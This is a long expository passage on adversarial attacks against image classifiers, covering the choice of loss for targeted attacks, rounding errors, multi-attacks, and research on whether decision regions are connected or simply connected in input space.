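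In real networks, the score for even a single target class can have local maxima that trap an iterative search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests that if a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, the iterative search is probably stuck. Both kinds of attack can also fail. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), neither a single targeted sign step nor repeated ones got any of the 1,135 MNIST test images of a 1 classified as a 0. Carlini and Wagner's iterative sign attack reached even the hardest targets on a different MNIST network, so the failure may well be due to the attack's settings rather than an unreachable target.

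### Cross-entropy, logit and margin losses

An attacker also has to choose the loss that the steps should lower. Targeted attacks mostly use one of these:

| Loss | What a step does | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log pₜ | Raises the target's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities | Classes that are unlikely at the moment |
| Margin loss, max zⱼ − zₜ | Raises the target's logit and lowers the highest rival's | Every rival except the highest |
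| Logit loss, −zₜ | Raises the target's logit | All rivals |

In the three-class example, the logit loss never works because its gradient step always points along (1, 0). The attack stays on a line that misses the target class, however often it recomputes the gradient. The margin loss succeeds because its gradient changes direction when the competitor takes the lead, and the cross-entropy gradient changes in a similar way.

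Cross-entropy has a different weakness, called saturation. When one class has almost all the probability, the loss may hardly change as the image changes. This can happen at the very start of an untargeted attack, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, which is tiny if the network is confident in the correct label. In a targeted attack, the target's probability starts low, so the factor 1 − pₜ on its logit gradient is close to 1, and the gradient fades only after the network classifies the image as the target.

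Saturation doesn't explain the 1% success rate in the 2016 study, because the iterative search also minimised cross-entropy from the same starting images and always succeeded.

A gradient that fades once the attack succeeds is a problem for attackers who want to raise the target's score further, usually so that the perturbation also works on other networks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that such attacks had failed to converge because they were commonly run for only a few iterations. The logit loss suits longer runs because, as *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) notes, its derivative with respect to the target's logit is always −1.

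*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its lead over other classes grew quickly only in the first few iterations. With the logit loss, both kept growing, but so did the logits of other classes, as expected, since that loss doesn't include them.

Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions for targeted MNIST attacks that tried to keep the perturbation short. Attacks using a margin loss computed from logits reached a randomly chosen target class every time. Computing the margin from probabilities instead lowered the success rate to between 44% and 74%, depending on how the attack kept pixels in range. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but their perturbations were 21% to 27% longer than those from the logit margin loss.

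They attribute this to the fixed weight that such an attack uses to balance the loss against the perturbation's length. A target's probability barely responds to small changes near the original image, but responds strongly near the decision boundary. A weight on the loss large enough to get the attack moving is then far too large later on, when the perturbation's length has little influence on the attack's steps.

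### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small probability can round to exactly zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the threshold at a logit gap of about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic. Above that threshold, a program that computes the target's probability and then takes its logarithm gets no usable gradient. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this.

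Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks. Distillation made their network's logits about 80 times larger, which rounded the gradients to zero and caused several earlier attacks to fail. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores a usable gradient. The one-step attack still failed after this correction, and they could not explain why.

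The same thing can happen in networks without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes zero gradients in classifiers that recognise marks on ballot papers, and replaces cross-entropy with a difference of logits.

Yu and colleagues analysed rounding errors before and after an attack succeeds. They rank the logits and split the gradient into one term for each gap between adjacent logits. Terms with small coefficients are more vulnerable to rounding. Before a targeted attack succeeds, the coefficient for the gap between the top two classes is the leading class's probability. Their published formula also subtracts the target's probability, apparently because the derivation counts it twice, but this makes little difference while that probability is much lower than the leading class's. After the attack succeeds, the coefficient is 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability, so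 it shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the target. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger after success, as long as the program computes the loss carefully.

To fix this, they divide all the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiply by a factor they recalculate at every step. They tested this only on untargeted attacks. The table shows robust accuracy for four of their networks after 100 PGD steps with each loss, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

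| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (neural level sets) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 (MMA training) | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

The first network has about 40% robust accuracy, but PGD with cross-entropy loss makes it look almost twice as robust. On the third network, changing the loss makes little difference, and all three versions of PGD miss many perturbations that AutoAttack finds.

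Rounding may not be the main reason rescaling helps. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the three highest logits are 3.8, 3.6 and 2.5. The top two are 0.2 apart, so dividing by that gap multiplies every logit by five. This reduces the third class's weight in the gradient from a third of the second class's weight to 0.4% of it. The step therefore changes direction even in exact arithmetic, and the loss behaves much more like a margin loss. Recalculating the extra factor, rather than leaving it at 1, changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

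### Higher loss without a new label

Raising the correct label's cross-entropy does not always bring an untargeted attack closer to success, even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two rivals 30% each, while another gives the correct class 45% and a single rival 55%. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second changes the label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a classifier for which the allowed perturbation with the highest cross-entropy keeps the correct label, while maximising the margin of a wrong class over the correct one finds a perturbation that changes it.

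*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared loss functions using Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. On a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of the images with untargeted cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. Cross-entropy reached 98.0% when the attack picked one promising wrong class partway through and targeted it from then on. Square doesn't use gradients, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that untargeted cross-entropy rewards changes that spread probability over several wrong classes, while a fixed target concentrates it on one.

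The margin loss is not always better, as the last two rows of Yu and colleagues' table show. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that it was sometimes weaker than cross-entropy, though it was the most reliable loss on average. Using the two losses in turn within one untargeted attack lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average.

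## Separate intervals and patches of one class on lines and planes

Iterative attacks that start from different points can reach the same target label in different places. This may suggest that the target class is scattered over many separate regions, but it is easy to confuse three claims:

- A label returns along a line: the classifier predicts it, stops predicting it, and predicts it again farther along.
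- Attacks from different starting points end far apart, at inputs with the same label.
- The label's decision region is disconnected in the full input space, so at least two of its points have no path between them that stays inside the region.

A class can reappear along a line, and attacks can reach it at distant points, even when its region is connected. Suppose a classifier with two inputs predicts the target class wherever the distance from the origin is between 1 and 2. This region is a single ring, but a line through the origin crosses it twice, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. Two attacks could also end on opposite sides of the ring, and a path around it would join them. Similarly, a plane that cuts through the handle of a mug can show two separate discs, although the handle is one piece.

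A returning label does prove that the region is not convex.

### A correct label that returned twice

Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's untargeted gradient direction and recorded at each distance whether another network, ResNet-152, still labeled it correctly. ResNet-152 soon gave a wrong label. Farther along, its label became correct again, then wrong, then correct, and finally wrong. This description contains three wrong stretches, but Liu and colleagues count four. Either way, the correct label returned at least twice.

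They recorded only whether each prediction was right or wrong, so each stretch of wrong predictions may contain one label or several, and any particular wrong label may have appeared only once. The example is evidence about the correct class of one photograph, but it does not show that a target class chosen by an attacker occupies several intervals.

Because the correct label can return at larger distances, Liu and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled both networks by increasing the distance in steps of 0.1. This finds the first wrong stretch unless it is narrow enough to fall between two tested distances. Binary search would have been faster, but it assumes that the label changes only once. It starts with one distance where the label is correct and one where it is wrong, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half with one correct end and one wrong end. Suppose the label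 is correct up to a distance of 2, from 5 to 9 and from 12 to 19, and wrong everywhere else. A binary search between 0 and 32 tests 16, 24, 20 and 18 and closes in on 19, although a distance just over 2 would have been enough.

### How often labels return

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) provides evidence from more images. It attacked the ImageNet network Inception-v3 with untargeted FGSM at perturbation sizes from 1 to 40 grey levels, and the success rate fell at large sizes. Each image moves along one fixed direction, apart from clipping, so a falling success rate means that some images regained their correct label. If 80% of the images had a wrong label at one size and 75% at a larger one, at least 5% regained the correct label in between. The share could be higher, because other images may have lost their correct label over the same range.

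ResNet-152 misclassified the same FGSM images more and more often as the perturbation grew. But the misclassification rate can rise even if some images regain the correct label, as long as more images lose it.

Unoptimised lines give a better idea of what is typical. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) checked the straight line between every pair of ship test images that a network classified correctly. The network predicted "ship" along the full length of 89% of the lines. On the other 11%, it predicted something else partway, so the ship class had at least two intervals. These lines connect real images of one class, so the 11% may not apply to lines along a gradient.

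The closest evidence for a target class comes from *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), which tested images along a straight line between a real picture of the class and an image that a targeted attack had pushed into it. The network's confidence in the class was high at both ends but fell to almost zero in between. The two images therefore lie in separate intervals of the class on that line, though a curved path could still join them.

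### The hole in VGG-16's region

In the two-dimensional map of the anemone fish photograph, the patch that VGG-16 labels correctly has a small hole where its label is wrong. Any line in the plane that passes through the hole leaves the correct patch and then re-enters it. The other four networks have no such hole on this plane.

The hole may not be enclosed in the full input space. A tunnel through a piece of cheese looks like a closed hole on a slice across it, even though both ends are open.

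Liu and colleagues suggest that the hole may partly explain why small perturbations fool one network but not others. Perturbations with an RMS change of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels always fooled the network they were made for, while the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of the same images correctly. But this happened with all five networks, and only VGG-16's map has a hole. A plane with one random axis would miss most small holes, so the map can neither confirm nor rule out the explanation.

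The maps also don't establish how many patches each label has. Liu and colleagues refer to the 9 to 21 "regions" on each plane, but their table counts labels, so a label with two patches counts once. On a different plane, which contained a successful targeted perturbation, they drew each network's boundary for the target label as a closed curve. The curves had almost the same centre. Liu and colleagues mention no second patch of the target.

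### Lines and planes made to order

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) set out to build such patterns. A multi-attack is a single perturbation P that changes the labels of many images, each to its own target. To find one, Fort added the same P to every image, averaged the cross-entropy losses toward the targets, and lowered the average with the Adam optimiser. Most experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 images enlarged to fit it.

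The images in a multi-attack can also be points on one line. Fort started from a picture X of an aeroplane and found a perturbation P that gave class 111 at X + P, class 222 at X + 2P, and so on up to class 555 at X + 5P. Points between these were labelled as one of the neighbouring targets, so the pattern did not depend on exact distances. In a similar experiment, ten classes appeared in sequence along one line.

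Linear logits could also produce this sequence, because none of the five classes has to appear more than once. The experiment shows that an attacker can choose which labels appear on a line and in what order, but it is not an example of one class in several intervals.

Fort also started from a picture of a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, and optimised P so that every multiple from P to 60P would get the same label, "nematode". The label also held between those multiples and continued to about 160P.

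The planes contain separate patches of a chosen class. Fort optimised two perturbations together, which define a plane through the original picture, and specified the label at each of 288 grid points on that plane. The points labelled "laptop" form the letters AGI, and those labelled "turtle" form the outline of a tortoise, against a background of "daisy". Along a row of points through the letters, the label changes from laptop to daisy and back to laptop.

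Such planes may be extremely rare. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, two perturbations contain 6,144 adjustable values, which gives a search a lot of freedom to fit 288 labels. The result shows that a search can find such planes, but it doesn't measure how often a class returns along an ordinary line.

### Estimating the number of regions

Fort used multi-attacks to estimate how many regions surround an image. Suppose that each image has N regions around it, and that each region has one of C labels at random. A perturbation that moves one image into some region gives it the intended label with probability 1/C. For n images, the same perturbation gives all of them their intended labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ. If there are N such perturbations to try, at least one should work when

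N · (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1

Taking logarithms gives the largest number of images that one perturbation can handle:

n ≈ log N / log C

Fort measured n, the number of images that could be attacked together, and used it to estimate the number of regions as N ≈ Cⁿ, where C is the number of classes. With images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the attack reached every target within 200 steps for batches of up to about 160 images. If C is 1,000, N is about 10³⁰⁰ for n = 100 and 10⁴⁸⁰ for n = 160. Fort gives only the rough scale, 10 to a power in the hundreds.

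The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that each region around an image counts as a single attempt. An attacker can move the first image into the right region and then keep adjusting the perturbation within that region until the second image also gets the right label.

Suppose a perturbation has two values, p and q. The first image gets label A if p is positive and label B otherwise. The second gets A if q is positive and B otherwise. One perturbation can then produce any pair of labels:

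| | q positive | q negative |
|---|---|---|
| p positive | A, A | A, B |
| p negative | B, A | B, B |

Here n and C are both 2, so the formula gives four regions around each image, but there are actually two. With n images and n values, the formula gives 2ⁿ regions, but there are still two.

Cⁿ is the number of ways to assign labels to all the images together. If a perturbation exists for every assignment of 1,000 labels to 100 images, then there are at least 10³⁰⁰ different sets of perturbations, one for each assignment. These sets need not be separate regions around any one image.

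The same objection holds for 1,000 classes. Suppose a classifier is linear around each image, with different gradients for different images. Each image then has at most 1,000 regions around it, one per class. Setting all 999 logit differences for 150 images requires 149,850 equations, and a perturbation of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to satisfy them. If the gradients are linearly independent and the perturbation can be any size, one perturbation can give the 150 images any combination of labels. The formula would then give 10⁴⁵⁰ regions, although there are at most 1,000 around each image.

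Real networks are not linear over such distances, so an image may well have more than 1,000 regions around it, but multi-attacks do not measure how many.

### Pixels as an alternative explanation

Fort found that larger images were easier to attack in this way, which would be expected if an attacker's freedom comes partly from the number of pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found something similar for attacks on single images. In one comparison, reaching a chosen label took 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at a resolution of 64, but 2.2 times at 400.

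The pixel count only partly explains how many images one perturbation can attack at once. Fort judged by eye that this number grew with the logarithm of the resolution, much more slowly than the number of pixels. What the network has learned also matters. When he trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, one perturbation could attack more images at once than with the real labels, although the images were the same size. Averaging the logits of several small networks reduced the number.

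### Whether images respond independently

Multiplying the probabilities for n images assumes that their labels respond independently to the same perturbation. Fort tested this by adding different random noise to 64 copies of one picture, then using one perturbation to try to move each copy to its own target class. With little noise the attack failed, because the copies were nearly identical. It worked as well as on 64 separate pictures only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer assigned the copies to their original class.

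Different photographs can also respond alike to the same perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single perturbations that change the labels of most natural images, mostly to a few "dominant labels" that the search did not specify. In *FG-UAP* (2022), the most common label among the perturbed images was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. The explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) is that such a perturbation has features of its own, and the photographs act as noise beside them.

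Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, found a different kind of dependence in models that describe pictures in words. They optimised a single border, placed around pictures from several categories, to produce a different target text for each category, and then tested it on new pictures. Qwen2.5-VL gave the intended text for 93% of the new pictures with two categories and 31% with nine. Similar pictures must respond to the border in similar ways, because otherwise a border fitted to one set would not work on another.

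Li and colleagues say that Fort's multi-attacks work only on the images used to make them, so the dependence may be weaker in those attacks. They also propose a different geometry, in which the perturbation moves all the images to one distant part of the embedding space and the differences between the images then deflect them slightly toward different targets. If this also happens in multi-attacks, the crowded regions lie around the perturbation rather than around each original photograph.

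### Random labels and separate cells

The formula also assumes that every label is equally common around an image, which is unlikely. When Liu and colleagues made untargeted attacks on VGG-16, the network labelled 15% of the altered images "jigsaw puzzle". If all wrong labels were equally common, only about 0.1% of the images would get that label.

The formula's answer is too low when some labels are more common than others. Suppose there are only two labels, one filling 90% of the regions and the other 10%, and an attacker wants each label for 50 of 100 images. The chance that a random perturbation works is 0.3¹⁰⁰, compared with 0.5¹⁰⁰ if the labels were equally common. By the formula's logic, success would take about 10⁵² regions instead of 10³⁰. The estimate therefore has errors in both directions, and lowering it by a fixed factor would not correct it.

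Fort counts cells where the network is confident in one class, without checking whether cells of the same class are connected. Croce, Rauber and Hein point out in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) that a decision boundary continues from one linear piece of a network to the next, so one region can cover a great many pieces. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues found in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that images with similar predictions are generally connected, and that in trained networks the connecting paths are almost straight. Many of the cells in Fort's count could therefore belong to the same region.

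### Where attacks from many starts end

For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues ran untargeted PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower after adversarial training.

The end points themselves were far apart. The L2 distances between them were close to those between random points within the limit, and the angles between them were close to 90°. For CIFAR-10 and a limit of ε per value, the typical distance between two random points is

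ε · √(2 × 3,072 / 3) ≈ 45ε

At 8 grey levels, this is about 362 grey levels.

These distances are weaker evidence of separate maxima than they seem, because the starting points were just as far apart. If every run had moved by the same vector, the distances would not have changed. Angles near 90° are also normal for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss along the line connecting two end points of the attacks was highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, so the attacks had found distinct maxima. Even in the middle, however, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point within the perturbation limit.

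The loss can dip without changing the predicted label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above 2.3 means that the correct label has a probability below 10%, so the classifier predicts another label. A loss below 0.69 means that the correct label has a probability above 50%, so the classifier predicts it. If the loss falls from 10 at both ends of a line to 5 in the middle, the classifier is wrong along the whole line. It may still switch from one wrong label to another, and because the attacks were untargeted, the two end points may have different labels.

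Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from many random starts, and concluded that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to find much better maxima. *MixTrain* (2018) disputes this use of random starts. Its method chose starting points using a gradient calculated over a range of inputs instead of at one point, which raised PGD's success rate by up to 40%. Good starting points were unevenly spread, so random sampling rarely found them. Croce and colleagues searched for the closest wrong label one linear piece at a time, without following a gradient uphill. On some networks they found much shorter successful perturbations than PGD did, particularly when they measured L2 length on networks trained against L-infinity attacks. Similar losses from many random starts therefore do not show that an attack has found the worst perturbation.

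### Recent studies of repeated attacks

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026, *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*) repeated an untargeted attack with many random seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The attack raises randomly chosen pixel values until the label changes, then lowers each one as far as possible while keeping the label wrong. Different seeds gave different perturbations, so they concluded that the problem has many local optima.

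Different perturbations alone do not prove that a class has separate regions, because this attack would also find different perturbations on a linear classifier. Suppose two pixel values have equal weights and must rise by a total of 4 to change the label. One run may raise them by 4 and 0 and another by 1 and 3, but both end on the same straight boundary. Zarzecki and Arabas also found that solution quality varied between seeds. An attack that picks pixels at random could produce that variation too, since concentrating the change in one value gives a longer perturbation than sharing it between two.

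*MoCo-EA* (2026) tested perturbations on paths between the end points of separate attacks on ImageNet images. Perturbations on straight paths often failed when each had to work on several images, or on images from different classes. Those on curved paths optimised to connect the end points succeeded almost everywhere. Successful perturbations can therefore occupy two separate intervals on a straight line even when a curved path connects them.

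Mądry and colleagues' distance measurements have no close equivalent yet for targeted attacks on current networks. *GuidedRay* (2026) comes closest. It measures the average cosine between several directions toward the same target class on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, because similar directions make an attack search the same area repeatedly. But a direction toward a class does not show where an attack along it would end. A closer equivalent would run many targeted attacks on the same image, measure the distances between their end points, and check whether the network assigns the target label all along the lines between them.

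## Whether the patches are separate in the full input space

Since 2017, several groups have searched for paths that join two images of the same class without leaving its decision region. They found one for every pair they tried, including pairs in which a targeted attack had produced one of the images. This is much better evidence than a picture of a slice, but it covers only the pairs they tested.

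### Path-connected and simply connected regions

A region is path-connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. A path-connected region is simply connected if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A flat ring is path-connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A hollow ball with a thick shell is simply connected, because a loop around its equator can slide up to the pole and shrink there.

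The three-unit example from earlier shows how a slice can mislead. There the target's logit g(B) beat the source's constant logit of 1 for B between 0.5 and 1.5 and again beyond 2.5. Now give the network a second input, u, and let the target's logit be

g(B) + |u|

This takes two more hidden units, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). Nothing changes on the line u = 0, so a plot along it still shows two intervals. But g(B) is never negative, so at u = 1.2 the target's logit is at least 1.2 and the model predicts the target at every B. The table gives values along a path from one interval to the other.

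| Point (B, u) | (1, 0) | (1, 1.2) | (2, 1.2) | (3, 1.2) | (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Source logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target wins all the way along, so the two intervals belong to one region.

The source class is now the one in two pieces. One piece contains the original image and extends to the left. The other is a diamond around (2, 0), with corners at (1.5, 0), (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (2, −1), and the target region surrounds it completely. The target region is path-connected, but it is not simply connected because a loop around the diamond cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region.

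Adding a third input w that contributes |w| to the target's logit turns the diamond into a three-dimensional solid. A loop around the solid can then move past it, for instance through w = 1.2, and shrink to a point without leaving the target region. The target region is therefore simply connected, even though it still surrounds an isolated region of the source class.

Extra inputs can connect the patches only if the logits depend on them. If the target's logit were g(B) whatever the values of u and w, its two intervals would become two parallel slabs, and adding more unused inputs would not join them. The number of pixels therefore cannot show whether the patches are separate without evidence about how a network uses those pixels.

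### Building a path between two images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, introduced a simple search for paths between two images with the same predicted label:

1. Take the midpoint between the two images. If the network gives it another label, move it by the smallest perturbation that restores the right one.
2. Join the midpoint to both images with straight lines, and check the label at closely spaced points along them.
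3. If any label is wrong, repeat the procedure on each half.

The first step repairs a blend of two images by running a targeted attack on it. The second step checks points spaced about one ten-thousandth of the original distance apart.

They ran the search on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. The first kind joined two validation images with the same predicted label. The second joined a validation image to an image of something else that a targeted perturbation had moved into the same class. The third joined a validation image to random noise perturbed into the same class. One illustration shows several images that the network labels "puma", including an adversarial example and a noise image.

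The search found a path for every pair. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), reports similar results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are also in the 2016 study.

Many of these pairs would have looked disconnected on a slice. Fawzi and colleagues also mixed pairs of images from the same class in random proportions and tested the mixtures on three ImageNet networks. About 20% fell outside the class. So for at least a fifth of such pairs, the straight line between the images leaves the class and later re-enters it. In one CaffeNet example the line crosses four other regions, and the search still found a path around them. Most mixtures of five or more images fell outside the class, so the regions are far from convex.

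A typical path had about 10 intermediate points and was only 0.01% longer than the straight line. A path with a single corner halfway along would be that much longer if the corner were shifted sideways by 0.7% of the distance between the images. For two photographs that differ by an RMS of 80 grey levels, that shift is an RMS of about 0.6 grey levels.

The detours can be this small because ordinary networks are easy to attack. From almost any blend of two images, a slight targeted perturbation restores the wanted label. The same weakness makes the regions look broken into pieces on some slices and makes them easy to join. An adversarially trained network might need much longer detours, but none of the path searches described here tested such a network.

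The 2017 version says that a path "always exists" between points of the same region. The 2018 version says only that "evidence hints" at this, and a footnote adds that sampled points are not a formal certificate. The softer wording is right. If 0.3% of pairs were impossible to join, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But 1,000 pairs among 1,000 classes is about one pair per class, so a few classes could be split into large separate pieces without any sampled pair having a point in each piece.

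### Connections inside the network

In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) ran a smaller test on a ResNet-50, using 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, with the same kind of object in both images of a pair. Where the straight line between two images left the class, they used the nudged elastic band method, which treats the line as a chain of points joined by springs. Gradient steps lower the loss at every point while the springs keep the points spread out.

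They looked for paths between the images themselves and between the numbers the network computes from them at two of its layers.

| Where the path runs | Straight path works | Only a curved path works | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Last hidden layer | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The logits are linear in the last hidden layer's outputs, so no class can disappear and return along a straight line there. This made the bottom row's result almost guaranteed. A path in a hidden layer may also pass through values that no image produces. For these reasons, only the top row is evidence about whether the patches are separate.

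All 25 pairs consisted of real images, and even if 11% of such pairs failed, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures among 25. Gu and Borovykh say more experiments would be needed to find out whether every pair in a class is connected.

### Barriers between real and adversarial images

Vrabel and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the loss for the class to stay below 0.001 along the path, which means a probability above 99.9%, apart from small bumps they could remove with more work. On the straight line between two images A and C, they found the point B with the highest loss. They then moved B only at right angles to the line to lower its loss, and joined A and C through the new point.

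For real images of the same class, GoogLeNet usually needed one such correction. The corrected image looked almost the same as the uncorrected one, and the largest change to any pixel was 1% to 5% of the maximum pixel value. One correction also joined two synthetic inputs that the network classified as golf balls with near certainty, although one of them contained only a fine, noise-like pattern.

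Attacked images were harder to connect. Vrabel and colleagues altered a picture of a revolver so that the model classified it as a golf ball, then tried to connect it to a picture of a real golf ball. One correction to the path left new barriers on both halves, and a second round of correction on each half removed them.

To find out whether this was typical, they measured the highest loss on 5,000 straight lines of each kind, five per ImageNet class.

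| Pair | Mean highest loss | Median highest loss | Class probability at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images | 2.27 | 1.79 | 17% |
| Real image and attacked image | 5.82 | 5.99 | 0.25% |

A class with a probability of 17% can still be the most likely of 1,000 classes, but one with 0.25% almost certainly isn't. The typical line from a real image to an attacked one therefore leaves the class and comes back, so patches reached by attacks look separate along a line far more often than patches containing real images do.

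The 5,000 lines give evidence about the barriers but don't show whether a path goes around them. Vrabel and colleagues built complete low-loss paths only for selected examples, and succeeded on all of them. The CaffeNet study, with 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 perturbed noise images, is still the larger test of whether an attack ends in the same region as real members of the class.

### Percolation as a possible explanation

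Vrabel and colleagues suspect that inputs with similar outputs are connected mainly because the input space has so many dimensions. Their conjecture is about networks with random weights, and they sketch a proof of it.

The sketch divides the input space into cubes so small that the output barely changes inside one, and labels each cube with the range its output falls in. A path is a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label. If the labels were random and independent, this would be a problem in percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells form a cluster that spans the grid.

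On a flat square grid, about 59% of the cells must be filled for a large connected cluster to form. In d dimensions, each cube has so many neighbours that the required share is only about 1/d. For an ImageNet-sized input, a label found on one cube in 1,000 would be about 150 times as common as required. The chance that a given cube with that label lies outside the main cluster would fall exponentially with the number of dimensions.

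But the labels cannot be independent, because the cubes are made small so that neighbours have similar outputs. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the similarity to make connections easier. It does not always do so. In the slab example above, neighbouring cubes agree almost everywhere, yet the two slabs stay separate in any number of dimensions. The conjecture may still be true, since a random network is unlikely to ignore all but one of its inputs, but a proof would have to use how the output depends on the inputs as well as the number of inputs.

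The experimental support for untrained networks is limited. Vrabel and colleagues joined one pair of synthetic inputs with a path of four straight segments on a ResNet-18 with random weights and CIFAR-sized inputs. They could not produce suitable inputs for an untrained GoogLeNet. When they trained the ResNet-18, the barriers on straight lines shrank early on and then levelled off.

### Filling loops with surfaces

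Even if paths join every pair of points in a region, the region may have a hole that loops cannot shrink across. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested this by trying to stretch a surface across a loop without leaving the class. If that works, any path along one side of the loop can slide across the surface to the other side. Their procedure was as follows:

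1. Take four images with the same predicted label and join them into a loop with four paths, using the method of Fawzi and colleagues. The loop stays fixed from then on.
2. Fill the loop with a first surface by blending the four images in varying proportions.
3. Check the label at a grid of points on the surface. If any label is wrong, split the surface into four smaller patches.
4. Wherever a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, move it to a nearby point with the right one, using targeted steps like those of DeepFool.
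5. Check the new patches and keep splitting those that fail, up to a limit of 14 levels.

A patch passes if every point on its grid has the right label. It also passes if its four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of one another in weighted RMS change, in which case the procedure does not check the inside. If any patch reaches the limit without passing, the loop counts as unresolved.

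| Networks | Loops tested | Loops filled |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained ImageNet classifiers | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Two trained CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two adjusted random CIFAR-100 classifiers | 1,520 | 877 |

The ImageNet classifiers were four convolutional networks and two transformers, each with one loop per class. No loop needed more than 10 levels of splitting. The first surface passed unchanged for 41.5% of the loops on the transformer Swin-T, but for only 6.5% on DenseNet-121. The final surfaces for DenseNet-121 had about 24,000 patches on average. The median time per loop ranged from 13 to 35 minutes across the networks.

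The sides of the loops matter more than the surfaces for the question of separate patches. Each loop has four sides, so the ImageNet test also produced 24,000 paths between images of the same class, four for every class on every network. This test is much larger than the original and includes transformers, but all the corner images came from the dataset, so it doesn't cover images that an attack has moved into a class.

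One of the random networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average logit in these networks to spread the predictions over more classes. On average, about 7% of the sampled points on the first surface then had the right label, compared with 82% in the trained networks. The procedure stopped on the other 643 loops because it ran out of splits, so they may still be fillable. All four sides of each of these loops had the same label, so failing to fill one does not mean that its corners are in separate regions.

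The trained and random CIFAR-100 networks have the same input dimension, so high dimension cannot be the only reason loops were easy to fill in the trained networks. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the adjustment changes the decision regions and the loops had different corners.

### A control with a known hole

If a method also fills loops around real holes, it can't show whether a region has holes. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore built an artificial region with 3,072 inputs, where the label depends on only two and the region forms a ring in those two. They tested one loop that went around the hole and one that did not.

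When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, the procedure did not resolve the loop around it, leaving 14,732 patches at the splitting limit. The other loop passed immediately with a single patch. Holes with a radius of half a grey level or more always stopped the procedure. When the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less, the procedure missed the hole and wrongly counted the loop as filled.

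A classifier's label can change within half a grey level. In tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues, a first DeepFool step of about a tenth of a grey level was often enough to change an ImageNet label. A patch can therefore pass based on its four corners and still contain another class. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two finished Swin-T surfaces at 8,450 points, six points had the wrong label, and all six lay inside patches that had passed because they were small.

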